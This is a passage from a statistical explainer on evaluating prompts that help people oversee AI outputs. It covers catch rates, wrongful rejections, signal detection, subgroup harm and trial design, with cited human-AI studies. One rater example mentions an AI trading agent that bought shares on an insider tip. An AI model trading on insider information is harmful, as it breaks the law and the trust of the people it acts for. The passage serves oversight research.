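| Defending a first answer | Less agreement with the AI, whether it was right or wrong | That people were defending their answers |
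| Self-doubt | Falling confidence, and final answers worse than unaided ones | That lower confidence made people switch |
| Used-up attention | Recommendations followed with and without a required reply | That replying left less attention for the chatbot's messages |
| Rationalisation | The same choices as for used-up attention | That people argued themselves into accepting the suggestion |
| Selective correction | Distance from the fair score, by label and direction of error | Which beliefs about AI caused the difference |

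The predictions about who is harmed have even less support. None of these experiments measured a trait beforehand and showed that a prompt to think helped people at one end of the scale and harmed people at the other. Some of the predictions also conflict. Confident overseers should be more prone to defending a wrong first answer, and unconfident ones to giving up a right one. If both happen, making people answer first could harm confident overseers who work with a very accurate AI and unconfident overseers who work with a poor one. Researchers who tested only one of those AIs could then misidentify who is vulnerable when working with the other.

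## Can overseers catch more AI errors and still be no more accurate?

Whether a prompt does harm can depend on how accurate the AI is, even if every overseer responds to the prompt in the same way. Suppose a prompt raises both the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate. If the AI is nearly always right, there are few errors to catch and many correct answers to reject by mistake, so the extra catches may not make up for the extra wrongful rejections.

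### When extra catches pay for themselves

If *p* is the share of AI outputs that are right, then

accuracy = *p* × (1 − wrongful rejection rate) + (1 − *p*) × catch rate.

Suppose a prompt raises the catch rate by *g* and the wrongful rejection rate by *l*. Subtracting accuracy without the prompt from accuracy with it leaves

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*.

This is zero when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the AI is right more often than that, the prompt lowers accuracy.

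A prompt that raised the catch rate by 20 percentage points and the wrongful rejection rate by 5 would leave overseers' accuracy unchanged if the AI were right 80% of the time (0.20/(0.20 + 0.05)). The table shows the effect on 10,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs that are right | Extra errors caught | Extra right outputs rejected | Change in accuracy | Net benefit if a missed error counts ten times |
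|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 500 | 375 | +1.25 points | +4,625 |
| 80% | 400 | 400 | 0 | +3,600 |
| 95% | 100 | 475 | −3.75 points | +525 |
| 99% | 20 | 495 | −4.75 points | −295 |

The last column is there because accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the property firm's reviewer rejects a correct notice period, a colleague spends ten minutes confirming it, but if the reviewer accepts a wrong one, the client may miss the date for ending the lease. Counting each missed error as ten wrongful rejections raises the break-even point, now 10*g*/(10*g* + *l*), from 80% to about 97.6%.

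So a prompt can lower accuracy, which is what "harm" means here, and still be worth using. The factor of ten is only an illustration. An organisation should choose its own weight before seeing any results, because almost any prompt that raises the catch rate will look good if the weight is large enough.

The formula also assumes that *g* and *l* stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, in which case a prompt tested with a poor AI would help them catch a smaller share of errors with a good one.

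### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues ran the AI oversight experiment that comes closest to testing the "consider the opposite" technique. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked, but could not look anything up. When the researchers had put the questions directly to the chatbot beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

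Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the chatbot, one for each answer. Everyone gave the probability that each answer was right before using the chatbot and again afterwards. Recchia and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the chatbot's answer in log-odds:

log-odds = ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)],

where *q* is the probability a person gives to that answer. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 1 at about 73% and 2 at about 88%. The scale makes a move from 73% to 88% count as much as a move from 50% to 73%, because each multiplies the odds by the same amount.

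People who had read both arguments moved towards the chatbot's answer by 1.07 log-odds on average, compared with 1.60 for the others. Starting from 50%, those shifts would take someone to about 74% and 83%. The arguments made people more cautious about the chatbot. A good prompt should increase caution more when the chatbot is wrong than when it is right, but the researchers found no sign of this (p = 0.48).

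The accuracy figures are more encouraging. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than those who had not (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. But they had not planned this comparison, and the planned test of overall improvement showed no benefit. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The reported intervals imply that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10.

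A large benefit on wrong answers can easily go unnoticed in an overall figure like this. The chatbot answered only one question in four wrongly, so a 20-point gain on those questions adds just 5 points overall. A rise of 6 or 7 points in wrongful rejections of correct answers would cancel that gain, and a study this size could miss a rise that small.

Neither group was more accurate than the chatbot, which was designed to be right 75% of the time. People who had not read the arguments did significantly worse than they would have by accepting every answer.

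Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases in which the chatbot was originally wrong. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The researchers could trace only 40 correct answers, about one in five of the 192 cases, to good questioning, in which participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together.

### Being right and being sure

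Accuracy is the same whether a person gives the right answer a probability of 51% or 99%. Calibration measures how closely such probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they call 70% likely turn out to be right.

The Brier score measures the quality of these probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Giving the right answer 80% scores 0.04, and giving it 20% scores 0.64. People score better when they are calibrated and when they can tell likely answers from unlikely ones.

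Reading both arguments made people do worse on this measure. Their average score was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.080 for the difference. The paper doesn't give the formula for the score, and two versions are in common use. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25 in one version and 0.50 in the other, so we can tell which group did better, but not whether either group did better than that person.

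Recchia and colleagues explain the result by noting that the two groups were about equally accurate, but people without the arguments were more confident in a chatbot that was usually right. That is probably not the whole explanation. If a chatbot is right three times in four, the best single probability to give all its answers is 75%. Giving them all 74% scores 0.188 in the simpler version, and giving them all 83% scores 0.194, so extra confidence spread evenly over the questions would have made the score slightly worse. People who read both arguments probably also misplaced their confidence, perhaps becoming sure on some questions and wavering on others for no good reason.

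Poor calibration matters most when an organisation uses overseers' confidence to decide what to check again. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a wrongful rejection, an overseer should reject an output whenever its probability of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a missed error is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, so an overseer who is 85% sure that the AI is right should still reject its answer. The less accurate the overseer's probability estimates are, the less reliable this rule is.

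### Did reasoning ability matter?

After the main task, participants took a numeracy test (working out chances and percentages) and a newer version of the trick questions that measure cognitive reflection. People who were better with numbers were slightly more accurate on the main task (a correlation of 0.25), but cognitive reflection had no detectable relationship with accuracy. When the researchers added both scores to their main statistical models, neither predicted any of the outcomes, including how far people moved towards the chatbot's answer. Telling people they could earn a £6 bonus had no detectable effect either.

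These null results provide little evidence about who gains from seeing both arguments. The models measured whether numerate or reflective people did better in general, not whether the arguments' effect varied with numeracy or reflection scores.

### Research that made people surer

Participants in the second study had more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who spent several weeks answering 48 questions on surgery, the two areas of law and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to check its answer.

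Researching GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that finding support for any of the surrounding claims made people surer of the conclusion. For example, a reviewer might confirm that the AI has a lease's start date and rent right, then become more confident in what it says about the notice period, which depends on neither.

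Some of this could happen without bias. Most of the statements in a wrong answer may be true, so even an unbiased overseer who checks them will mostly find support for the answer. Either way, overseers should check the step that decides the answer.

The suggested questions did not improve accuracy. People who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first of two waves of participants, people who received the questions did significantly worse (72% against 74%). That gap disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions. The second wave had only 39 people, so it is hard to say whether the payment was the reason.

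Judging by the probabilities, people with the suggested questions moved towards GPT-4's answer as far as everyone else when it was wrong, but less far when it was right. The suggestions seem to have raised doubts only about the correct answers. If *g* is zero and *l* is not, a prompt lowers accuracy with any AI that is ever right, and giving more weight to missed errors cannot make up for the loss. Poor questions may be to blame. For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

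Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would score exactly 75%, so heavy deference would produce the narrow spread seen in the main study. Seeing the answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. That would be a sign reversal, but the evidence is only suggestive because the group had just ten people and was not part of the random assignment.

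### Fewer corrections, almost the same accuracy

People working with an AI can be more accurate than either alone, even if they evaluate the AI's answers poorly. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the chatbot for longer were less often right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered what they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things that the AI doesn't.

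In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much such knowledge remains and what happens to it when an AI helps. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. Some asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others tested reasoning or factual knowledge.

Raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers, in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. Three people rated each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

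| Kind of help | Group right when the model was wrong | Change when the model was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

The break-even formula shows how such a large drop can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Working alone, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. A loss of 16.1 points on the other 34.7% lowers accuracy by 5.6 points, and a gain of 7.3 points on the 65.3% raises it by 4.8, for a net change of −0.8 points. If Sonnet had been right 90% of the time and the two rates had changed by the same amounts, its help would have raised accuracy by about 5 points. An organisation that looked only at accuracy would then have seen an improvement, even though the tool left far more of the model's errors uncorrected.

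The 36.7% is how often raters without help were right when Sonnet was wrong. It is not quite a catch rate, because these raters never saw Sonnet's answer and so had nothing to reject. Sonnet also answered separately for this comparison, and on some factual questions it could search the web then but not when helping raters. Its scored answer was therefore not always the advice it gave raters.

The comparison also doesn't establish that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. They also report correcting two mistakes that had each distorted the apparent effect of the help. On one set of questions, the group without help initially had about seven raters per question instead of three, and larger groups vote more accurately. On another set, their software had discarded about a quarter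 of the unassisted answers because of how people typed them.

The effect varied greatly with the task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine should treat groups of people differently, but Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on factual questions that needed a web search. Raters spotted 89.7% of unsafe robot plans on their own, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues did not analyse whether the help affected some kinds of rater more than others.

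Putting the right answer in front of people may not be enough. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception. In one example, an AI trading agent had bought shares after an insider's tip and mentioned the tip in its report. Three raters without help correctly judged that the report was not deceptive. Three others who saw short arguments for both verdicts all judged it deceptive, though they were less confident than the first three.

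This may not conflict with the first study by Recchia and colleagues, in which arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Everyone in that study used the chatbot, whereas Shi and colleagues compared people who had AI help with people who had none. Seeing both sides could well be better than seeing one and still worse than seeing neither. Similarly, in the meal experiment, cognitive forcing recovered only part of what people lost by seeing wrong advice.

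### More suspicious or more skilled?

An overseer can catch more errors by becoming more suspicious of everything or by getting better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than right ones, but some right outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The overseer rejects any output that looks more suspicious than a certain threshold.

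Discrimination, written *d′*, is how far apart right and wrong outputs look to the overseer:

*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful rejection rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. The threshold, written *c*, is

*c* = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful rejection rate)].

A lower *c* means the overseer needs less reason to reject an output. Both formulas assume that the overseer's impressions of right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, which is a convenient approximation.

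Suppose an overseer catches 50% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. The table shows two ways a prompt could raise the catch rate to 65%.

| | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | *d′* | Accuracy, AI right 75% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| More suspicious | 65% | 18% | 1.30 | 77.8% | 81.2% |
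| More skilled | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 83.8% | 88.8% |

In the second row, discrimination has hardly changed. The overseer has lowered the threshold from 0.64 to 0.27 and rejects more outputs, both right and wrong. In the third row, the overseer is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The calculated threshold also falls, to 0.45, even though the overseer rejects no more right outputs than before, because *c* is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifts as they move apart. Reports of *d′* and *c* should therefore include the two underlying rates.

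In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people without AI did. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in *d′*, which measures how well people could tell sets with a theme from sets without one. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people without AI.

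In that experiment, people who knew more about the task had a higher *d′*, but their threshold was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices to a shift in threshold, but the result does not show whether recommendations moved both groups' thresholds equally.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which training mostly improved analysts' skill at recognising AI-generated images. The training showed them 50 generated images and only seven real ones, which could have taught them to call everything fake. However, *d′* rose by 0.36, while their threshold for calling an image fake shifted only slightly and not significantly.

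### One prompt, two overseers

The same prompt could produce both rows of the table. Suppose the property firm asks two reviewers to write down two reasons why each of the AI's answers may be wrong. The first knows property law, so when an answer is wrong, looking for reasons leads this reviewer to the clause that overrides it. When an answer is right, the reviewer checks the reasons against the lease and rejects them. The second reviewer can't tell a good reason from a bad one and counts each as a mark against the answer. Right and wrong answers then look more suspicious by about the same amount, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

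Both reviewers now catch 65% of the errors instead of 50%. If the firm tested them only on leases with seeded errors, it would conclude that the prompt had helped them equally. But with an AI that is right 75% of the time, the first reviewer's accuracy rises by 3.75 points and the second's falls by 2.25, for an average gain of 0.75 points. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the first gains 0.75 points and the second loses almost 7.

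No experiment has shown this split in people, but something like it happens among AI systems that check other AI systems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, each with a more or less detailed account of the checks supposedly behind it. The models caught nearly every error regardless of the account. But as the accounts became more detailed, one model's wrongful rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, while two others' barely changed. A test that counted only caught errors would have missed this. Human overseers may respond differently, but the experiment shows that the same material can shift one overseer's threshold much more than another's.

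Whether the prompt leaves the second reviewer worse off also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. If a missed error counts ten times as much as a wrongful rejection, the prompt benefits both reviewers when the AI is right 75% of the time. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the first reviewer still benefits, and the second does about as well with the prompt as without it.

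## How can a real subgroup effect be told from noise?

Suppose the property firm wants to know whether its reviewers really divide in this way. It has each of them judge 20 of the AI's answers with the prompt and 20 without, then compares the two scores. Many reviewers do worse with the prompt, some of them much worse. The firm would see much the same thing if the prompt helped everyone equally, so these scores alone don't show that the prompt harms anyone.

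### Harm that comes from chance

Say that in the long run every reviewer gets 70% of answers right without the prompt and 75% with it. Nobody's score on 20 answers will match these figures exactly. The standard error of a score is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*],

where *p* is long-run accuracy and *n* is the number of answers. For 70% and 20 answers, that is about 10 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 14.5 points, which is nearly three times the true gain. On a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 14.5, about 36% of the area lies below zero, so over a third of the reviewers would seem to be harmed by a prompt that harms nobody.

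That figure includes half of the ties, which occur because scores on 20 answers move in steps of 5 points. About 30% of reviewers would score lower with the prompt, and another 13% would score the same with and without it. About one in ten would seem to lose 15 points or more. Even with about 160 answers in each condition, enough to cut the standard error to 5 points, 16% of reviewers would still seem to lose.

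Research on fact-checking has had this problem for years with backfires, in which a correction increases belief in the false claim. In a well-known 2010 experiment, Nyhan and Reifler corrected the claim that weapons of mass destruction had turned up in Iraq, and conservatives came to believe it more. When they repeated the test, conservatives as a whole showed no backfire, but those who thought Iraq was the country's most important problem did. Other researchers then reported backfires in other subgroups, which varied from study to study.

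Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reviewed this work and found backfires in 37% of the measures that used a single question but only 8% of those that combined several. Single questions tend to be less reliable, meaning that the same person's answers vary more from day to day. The researchers also simulated a correction that lowered everyone's belief by 2.5 points. When the measure was unreliable, more of the people with low initial ratings appeared to increase their belief in the claim.

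Two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, tested whether correcting a false claim makes some people believe it more. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, asked people how far they believed 21 false claims, such as that Marmite is made mainly from meat, and asked again three weeks later. Some people read corrections after their first ratings and others did not. In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of people who had read the correction to a claim raised their rating of it by two points or more, but so did 24.0% of people who had read no correction. The increases are therefore not evidence that corrections backfired for a minority. No claim in either experiment had a significantly higher rate of such increases with a correction than without one.

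Corrections seemed to backfire most on the claims that people rated least consistently (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and backfire rate). With only 21 claims, this doesn't prove that noise alone was responsible. The less reliable claims also tended to be unfamiliar, and people may have rated them inconsistently because they had no settled opinion. But the comparison with uncorrected people doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

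Some backfires remain even with better measures. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier experiment with multi-question measures and did not find the backfire that the original had reported. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* did find some backfires, mostly small and dependent on context. After watching short videos about manipulation techniques, people were sometimes worse at judging content that was not manipulative, which resembles a higher wrongful rejection rate.

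### What a two-group trial can't reveal

The firm could instead run an ordinary trial that shows the prompt to a random half of its reviewers. Suppose thousands of reviewers judge the same answer, and 60% are right without the prompt and 65% with it. Each reviewer belongs to one of four types, but nobody can observe which.

| Without the prompt | With the prompt | Type | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
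| Right | Right | Unaffected | *r* |
| Right | Wrong | Harmed | *h* |
| Wrong | Right | Helped | *b* |
| Wrong | Wrong | Unaffected | *w* |

Random assignment gives both halves the same mix of types, so the trial supplies two equations:

*r* + *h* = 0.60 and *r* + *b* = 0.65.

The four shares must also add up to 1. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so many mixtures fit the results. The first equation gives *h* = 0.60 − *r*, so *h* reaches its minimum of zero when *r* is 0.60. Combining all three equations gives *w* = *r* − 0.25. Since *w* can't be negative, *r* must be at least 0.25, so *h* can't exceed 0.35.

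The prompt may therefore have harmed nobody and helped 5% of reviewers, or harmed 35% and helped 40%. In general, if *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares who are right without and with the prompt,

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁).

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that no analysis of such data can narrow these limits without further information or assumptions. More reviewers would only make the 60% and 65% estimates more precise. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, show that if both percentages lie between 5% and 95%, even an infinitely large trial can't rule out harm, benefit or no effect for a given person with 95% confidence.

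The prompt could harm 35% of reviewers, the upper limit, only if everyone who was wrong with it would have been right without it. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that only extreme conditions produce the limits, but ruling out those conditions requires evidence from outside the trial.

Information about reviewers can narrow the range. Suppose half of them know property law, and the prompt raises their accuracy from 85% to 97%, while the accuracy of the other half falls from 35% to 33%. The overall figures are still 60% and 65%. Applying the formula to each half gives a harmed share of 0 to 3% among the knowledgeable reviewers and 2% to 35% among the others. The average is 1% to 19% overall, which is much narrower and excludes zero.

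Researchers can get a single number by making a strong assumption, such as rank invariance, under which the intervention may change people's results but not their order from best to worst. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate that mandatory structured repayments would benefit about 90% of borrowers. For the firm's trial, it would put the harmed share at zero, because a reviewer could go from right to wrong only by falling behind others who went from wrong to right. The firm therefore can't use rank invariance to find out what share of reviewers were harmed.

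The definition of harm is also a problem, because whether a reviewer gets one answer right depends partly on luck, such as which clause they read first. If every reviewer had a 60% chance of being right without the prompt and 65% with it, and luck worked independently in the two situations, then 0.60 × 0.35 = 21% would be right without the prompt and wrong with it. They would count as "harmed" on that answer even though the prompt improved everyone's chances. A more useful question for oversight is whether the prompt lowers a person's accuracy over many outputs, which researchers can estimate much better.

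### How many people does a comparison need?

A two-group trial can show whether the prompt's average effect differs between two kinds of reviewer. Detecting such a difference, called an interaction, takes far more people than detecting an average effect of the same size.

Suppose *N* people take part, half of them with the prompt, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is a difference between two means, each from *N*/2 people, so its standard error is

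√[σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)] = 2σ/√*N*.

Now divide the people into two equal groups. The interaction is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other, which involves four means, each from *N*/4 people:

√[4 × σ²/(*N*/4)] = 4σ/√*N*.

When an interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect, estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many people. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations therefore takes about 350 people, while an interaction of 0.3 takes about 1,400 and one of 0.15 takes about 5,600. The last figure is 16 times the first. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains this ratio. It applies if the interaction is half as large as the average effect,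 which is a reasonable assumption when an intervention works for nearly everyone but somewhat better for some.

A sign reversal violates that assumption. The next table applies the same formulas to the three patterns defined at the start, assuming accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| Effects in groups A and B | People needed to detect the average effect | People needed to detect the interaction |
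|---|---|---|
| +8 and +2 | 280 | 780 |
| +8 and 0 | 440 | 440 |
| +8 and −6 | 7,100 | 140 |

A large reversal is therefore easier to detect than an unequal gain, if researchers compare the right groups. But researchers would need about 200 members of B, or about 390 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting B's 6-point loss by itself.

These figures also assume that researchers know which group each person belongs to. If a short questionnaire puts one person in five in the wrong group, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of its true size, and the number of people needed nearly triples.

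Most experiments are far too small to detect an interaction reliably. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that the median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%. Small studies also exaggerate the interactions they detect. In Gelman's example, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and the interactions that reach significance look more than three times as large as they are.

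Data Colada, a blog on research methods, suggests that so many interaction studies have nonetheless seemed to succeed partly because researchers can mistake a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other for a difference between the groups. The meal experiment, as noted, had this weakness. Suppose a prompt seems to raise accuracy by 8 points in one group and 5 in the other, each with a standard error of 3.5. The first effect is significant (p = 0.02) and the second is not (p = 0.15), but the difference between them is only 3 points with a standard error of about 5, which could easily be due to chance.

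### Testing each person both ways

A better design is to switch the prompt on or off at random for each item a person judges. Each person's judgments with the prompt can then be compared with their own judgments without it, so differences in general ability no longer obscure the prompt's effect. Randomizing separately for each person also ensures that the prompt doesn't always appear with the same easy or hard answers.

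Researchers can then analyse all the judgments together with a varying-effects model, which lets the prompt's effect differ between people and between items:

*y*ᵢⱼ = α + *a*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + (β + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ)*x*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 if person *i* judges item *j* correctly and 0 if not, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the prompt was on and 0 if it was off. Average accuracy without the prompt is α, while *a*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ account for differences in people's ability and items' difficulty. The prompt's average effect is β. For person *i*, the average effect over many items is β + *u*ᵢ, and *v*ⱼ lets the effect vary by item. The remaining variation, *e*ᵢⱼ, is chance. Researchers usually fit a version in log-odds, which keeps predicted accuracy between 0 and 100%. They should also estimate separate effects for right and wrong AI outputs, in case the prompt only makes people more suspicious.

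The model treats the *u*ᵢ as draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The share of people whom the prompt truly harms is then the part of the curve below zero:

share harmed = Φ(−β/τ),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the average effect is 0.10 (10 percentage points) and the spread τ is also 0.10, the share is Φ(−1), or about 16%.

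To estimate τ, the model in effect subtracts the variation that chance would produce from the variation in people's observed effects. With 20 items in each condition, chance alone gives those effects a standard deviation of about 14 points. Adding a true spread of 10 points raises it to √(14² + 10²), or about 17. With 100 people, researchers could usually tell 17 from 14. If they simply counted the people who did worse with the prompt, they would estimate that it harmed about 28%.

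The model also moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the person has judged fewer items. In a group that gains 10 points on average, someone who seemed to lose 15 points would get an estimate of about +2, because a loss that large is probably mostly due to chance.

The design saves people too. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 6-point difference between two groups would take about 250 people instead of 780.

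Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, applied a similar model to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and are usually slower when the word names a different colour. In one dataset, nine people seemed to be faster on the mismatched words. But with 100 trials in each condition, a person's measured effect has a standard error of about 28 milliseconds, and the average effect in such tasks is only about 50 milliseconds. Once the model allowed for this noise, it seemed likely that nobody was truly faster on the mismatched words. They test this formally by comparing a model that lets individual effects be positive or negative with one that allows only positive effects. *Some do and some don't?* uses the same approach and concludes that people are quite alike in most of these tasks.

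A replication with overseers might turn out differently, because colour naming leaves little room for differences in knowledge. In a reply to Rouder and Haaf, von Bastian (2021) argues that an apparent reversal between people may only mean that researchers haven't yet found the mechanism. For example, if a prompt helped some reviewers and harmed others, the prompt might help whenever a reviewer knows the relevant law, and the same person could know the law for one lease but not for another.

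The share of people harmed is an estimate, and often a rough one. Vuorre, Kay and Bolger (2026), in *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity*, fitted a varying-effects model to the times that 59 people took to say that positive or negative words described them. Most people were quicker with positive words. The estimated mean and spread of the difference (−0.16 and 0.12 on a logarithmic scale) imply that about 9% of people are quicker with negative words. But the 95% interval for the spread runs from 0.08 to 0.16, so even with the mean held at −0.16, the share could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. The researchers recommend reporting an interval for the share as well as for the average.

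An interval doesn't account for error in the assumed shape of the curve. If half of the reviewers gained 20 points and the other half gained nothing, the mean effect and the standard deviation would both be 10 points. The formula would still estimate that 16% of reviewers were harmed, even though none were.

Knowing the share of people harmed also doesn't reveal who they are. Another reply to Rouder and Haaf, *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed* (2021), warns that researchers who use a model of this kind still need to check how reliable their measures are. They could estimate each person's effect separately from each half of the items and see whether the two estimates agree. In the example with a 10-point spread, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.2. With a correlation that low, a firm could learn roughly how many of its reviewers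 the prompt harms but still have little idea which ones to excuse from it.

### When one prompt affects the next item

Switching the prompt on and off creates a problem called carry-over. A reviewer who has just listed two reasons to doubt one answer may do the same for the next, even though the prompt is off. The prompt then affects the unprompted items too, so they are no longer a clean comparison.

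If a fraction *k* of the effect carries over for everyone, the trial will measure (1 − *k*) times each person's true effect. A prompt that adds 10 points, a third of which carries over, will seem to add about 6.7. Both the benefit and the harm look smaller, but the same people gain and lose, and the share harmed stays the same because β and τ shrink by the same factor.

Carry-over is a bigger problem when it varies between people. Someone who quickly makes a habit of what the prompt asks will do equally well with it on or off, so a trial could classify the people who learned most from the prompt as people it didn't help. Fatigue can similarly hide harm if replying to prompts leaves a person too tired to judge the unprompted items well.

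Researchers can look for carry-over by checking whether accuracy on an unprompted item depends on whether the item before it had a prompt. That check would miss a lasting habit, which raises accuracy on all later items. A separate group that never sees the prompt would reveal the habit, because its members would do worse on unprompted items than the main group. If carry-over is large, researchers could use longer blocks of prompted and unprompted items with breaks between them, or go back to assigning each person to one condition and accept the larger sample.

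### Does the effect change direction?

Suppose a trial finds that a prompt raises scores by 8 points in group A and lowers them by 2 in group B, each with a standard error of 3. The 10-point difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.02). But the loss in group B is smaller than its own standard error, so the prompt may well have had no effect there, or helped a little.

The statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for sign reversal in 1985, for medical trials in which a treatment might help some patients and harm others. For each group, the test divides the estimated effect by its standard error and squares the result. It then adds up the squares separately for the groups that seem to gain and the groups that seem to lose. Researchers can conclude that there is a reversal only if the smaller total exceeds a critical value. With two groups and the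 usual 5% threshold, that value is 2.71, so the effects must point in opposite directions and each must be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero. In the example, the totals are 7.1 for the gain and 0.4 for the loss. Since 0.4 is far below 2.71, the data don't establish a reversal. They don't show that group B is safe either, because its 95% interval runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4.

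Many moderators, such as need for cognition, are scores and not groups. For these, researchers can use a Johnson-Neyman analysis, which shows at which scores an effect is statistically significant. If *m* is a person's score, the model estimates the effect as a straight line,

effect(*m*) = β₁ + β₃*m*,

with a standard error that is smallest near the middle of the scores and grows towards the ends. The analysis finds the values of *m* at which the effect is about 1.96 standard errors from zero. To support a sign reversal, it must find a region of significant benefit at one end of the scale and a region of significant harm at the other, with people in both.

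*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) provides an example from outside AI oversight. The researchers had an OpenAI model replace emotive words in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news outlet, changing "attack" to "criticism", for instance. 176 conservatives read each headline in either its original or reworded form, chosen at random, and rated how open they were to its perspective on a seven-point scale. Rewording made no detectable difference on average.

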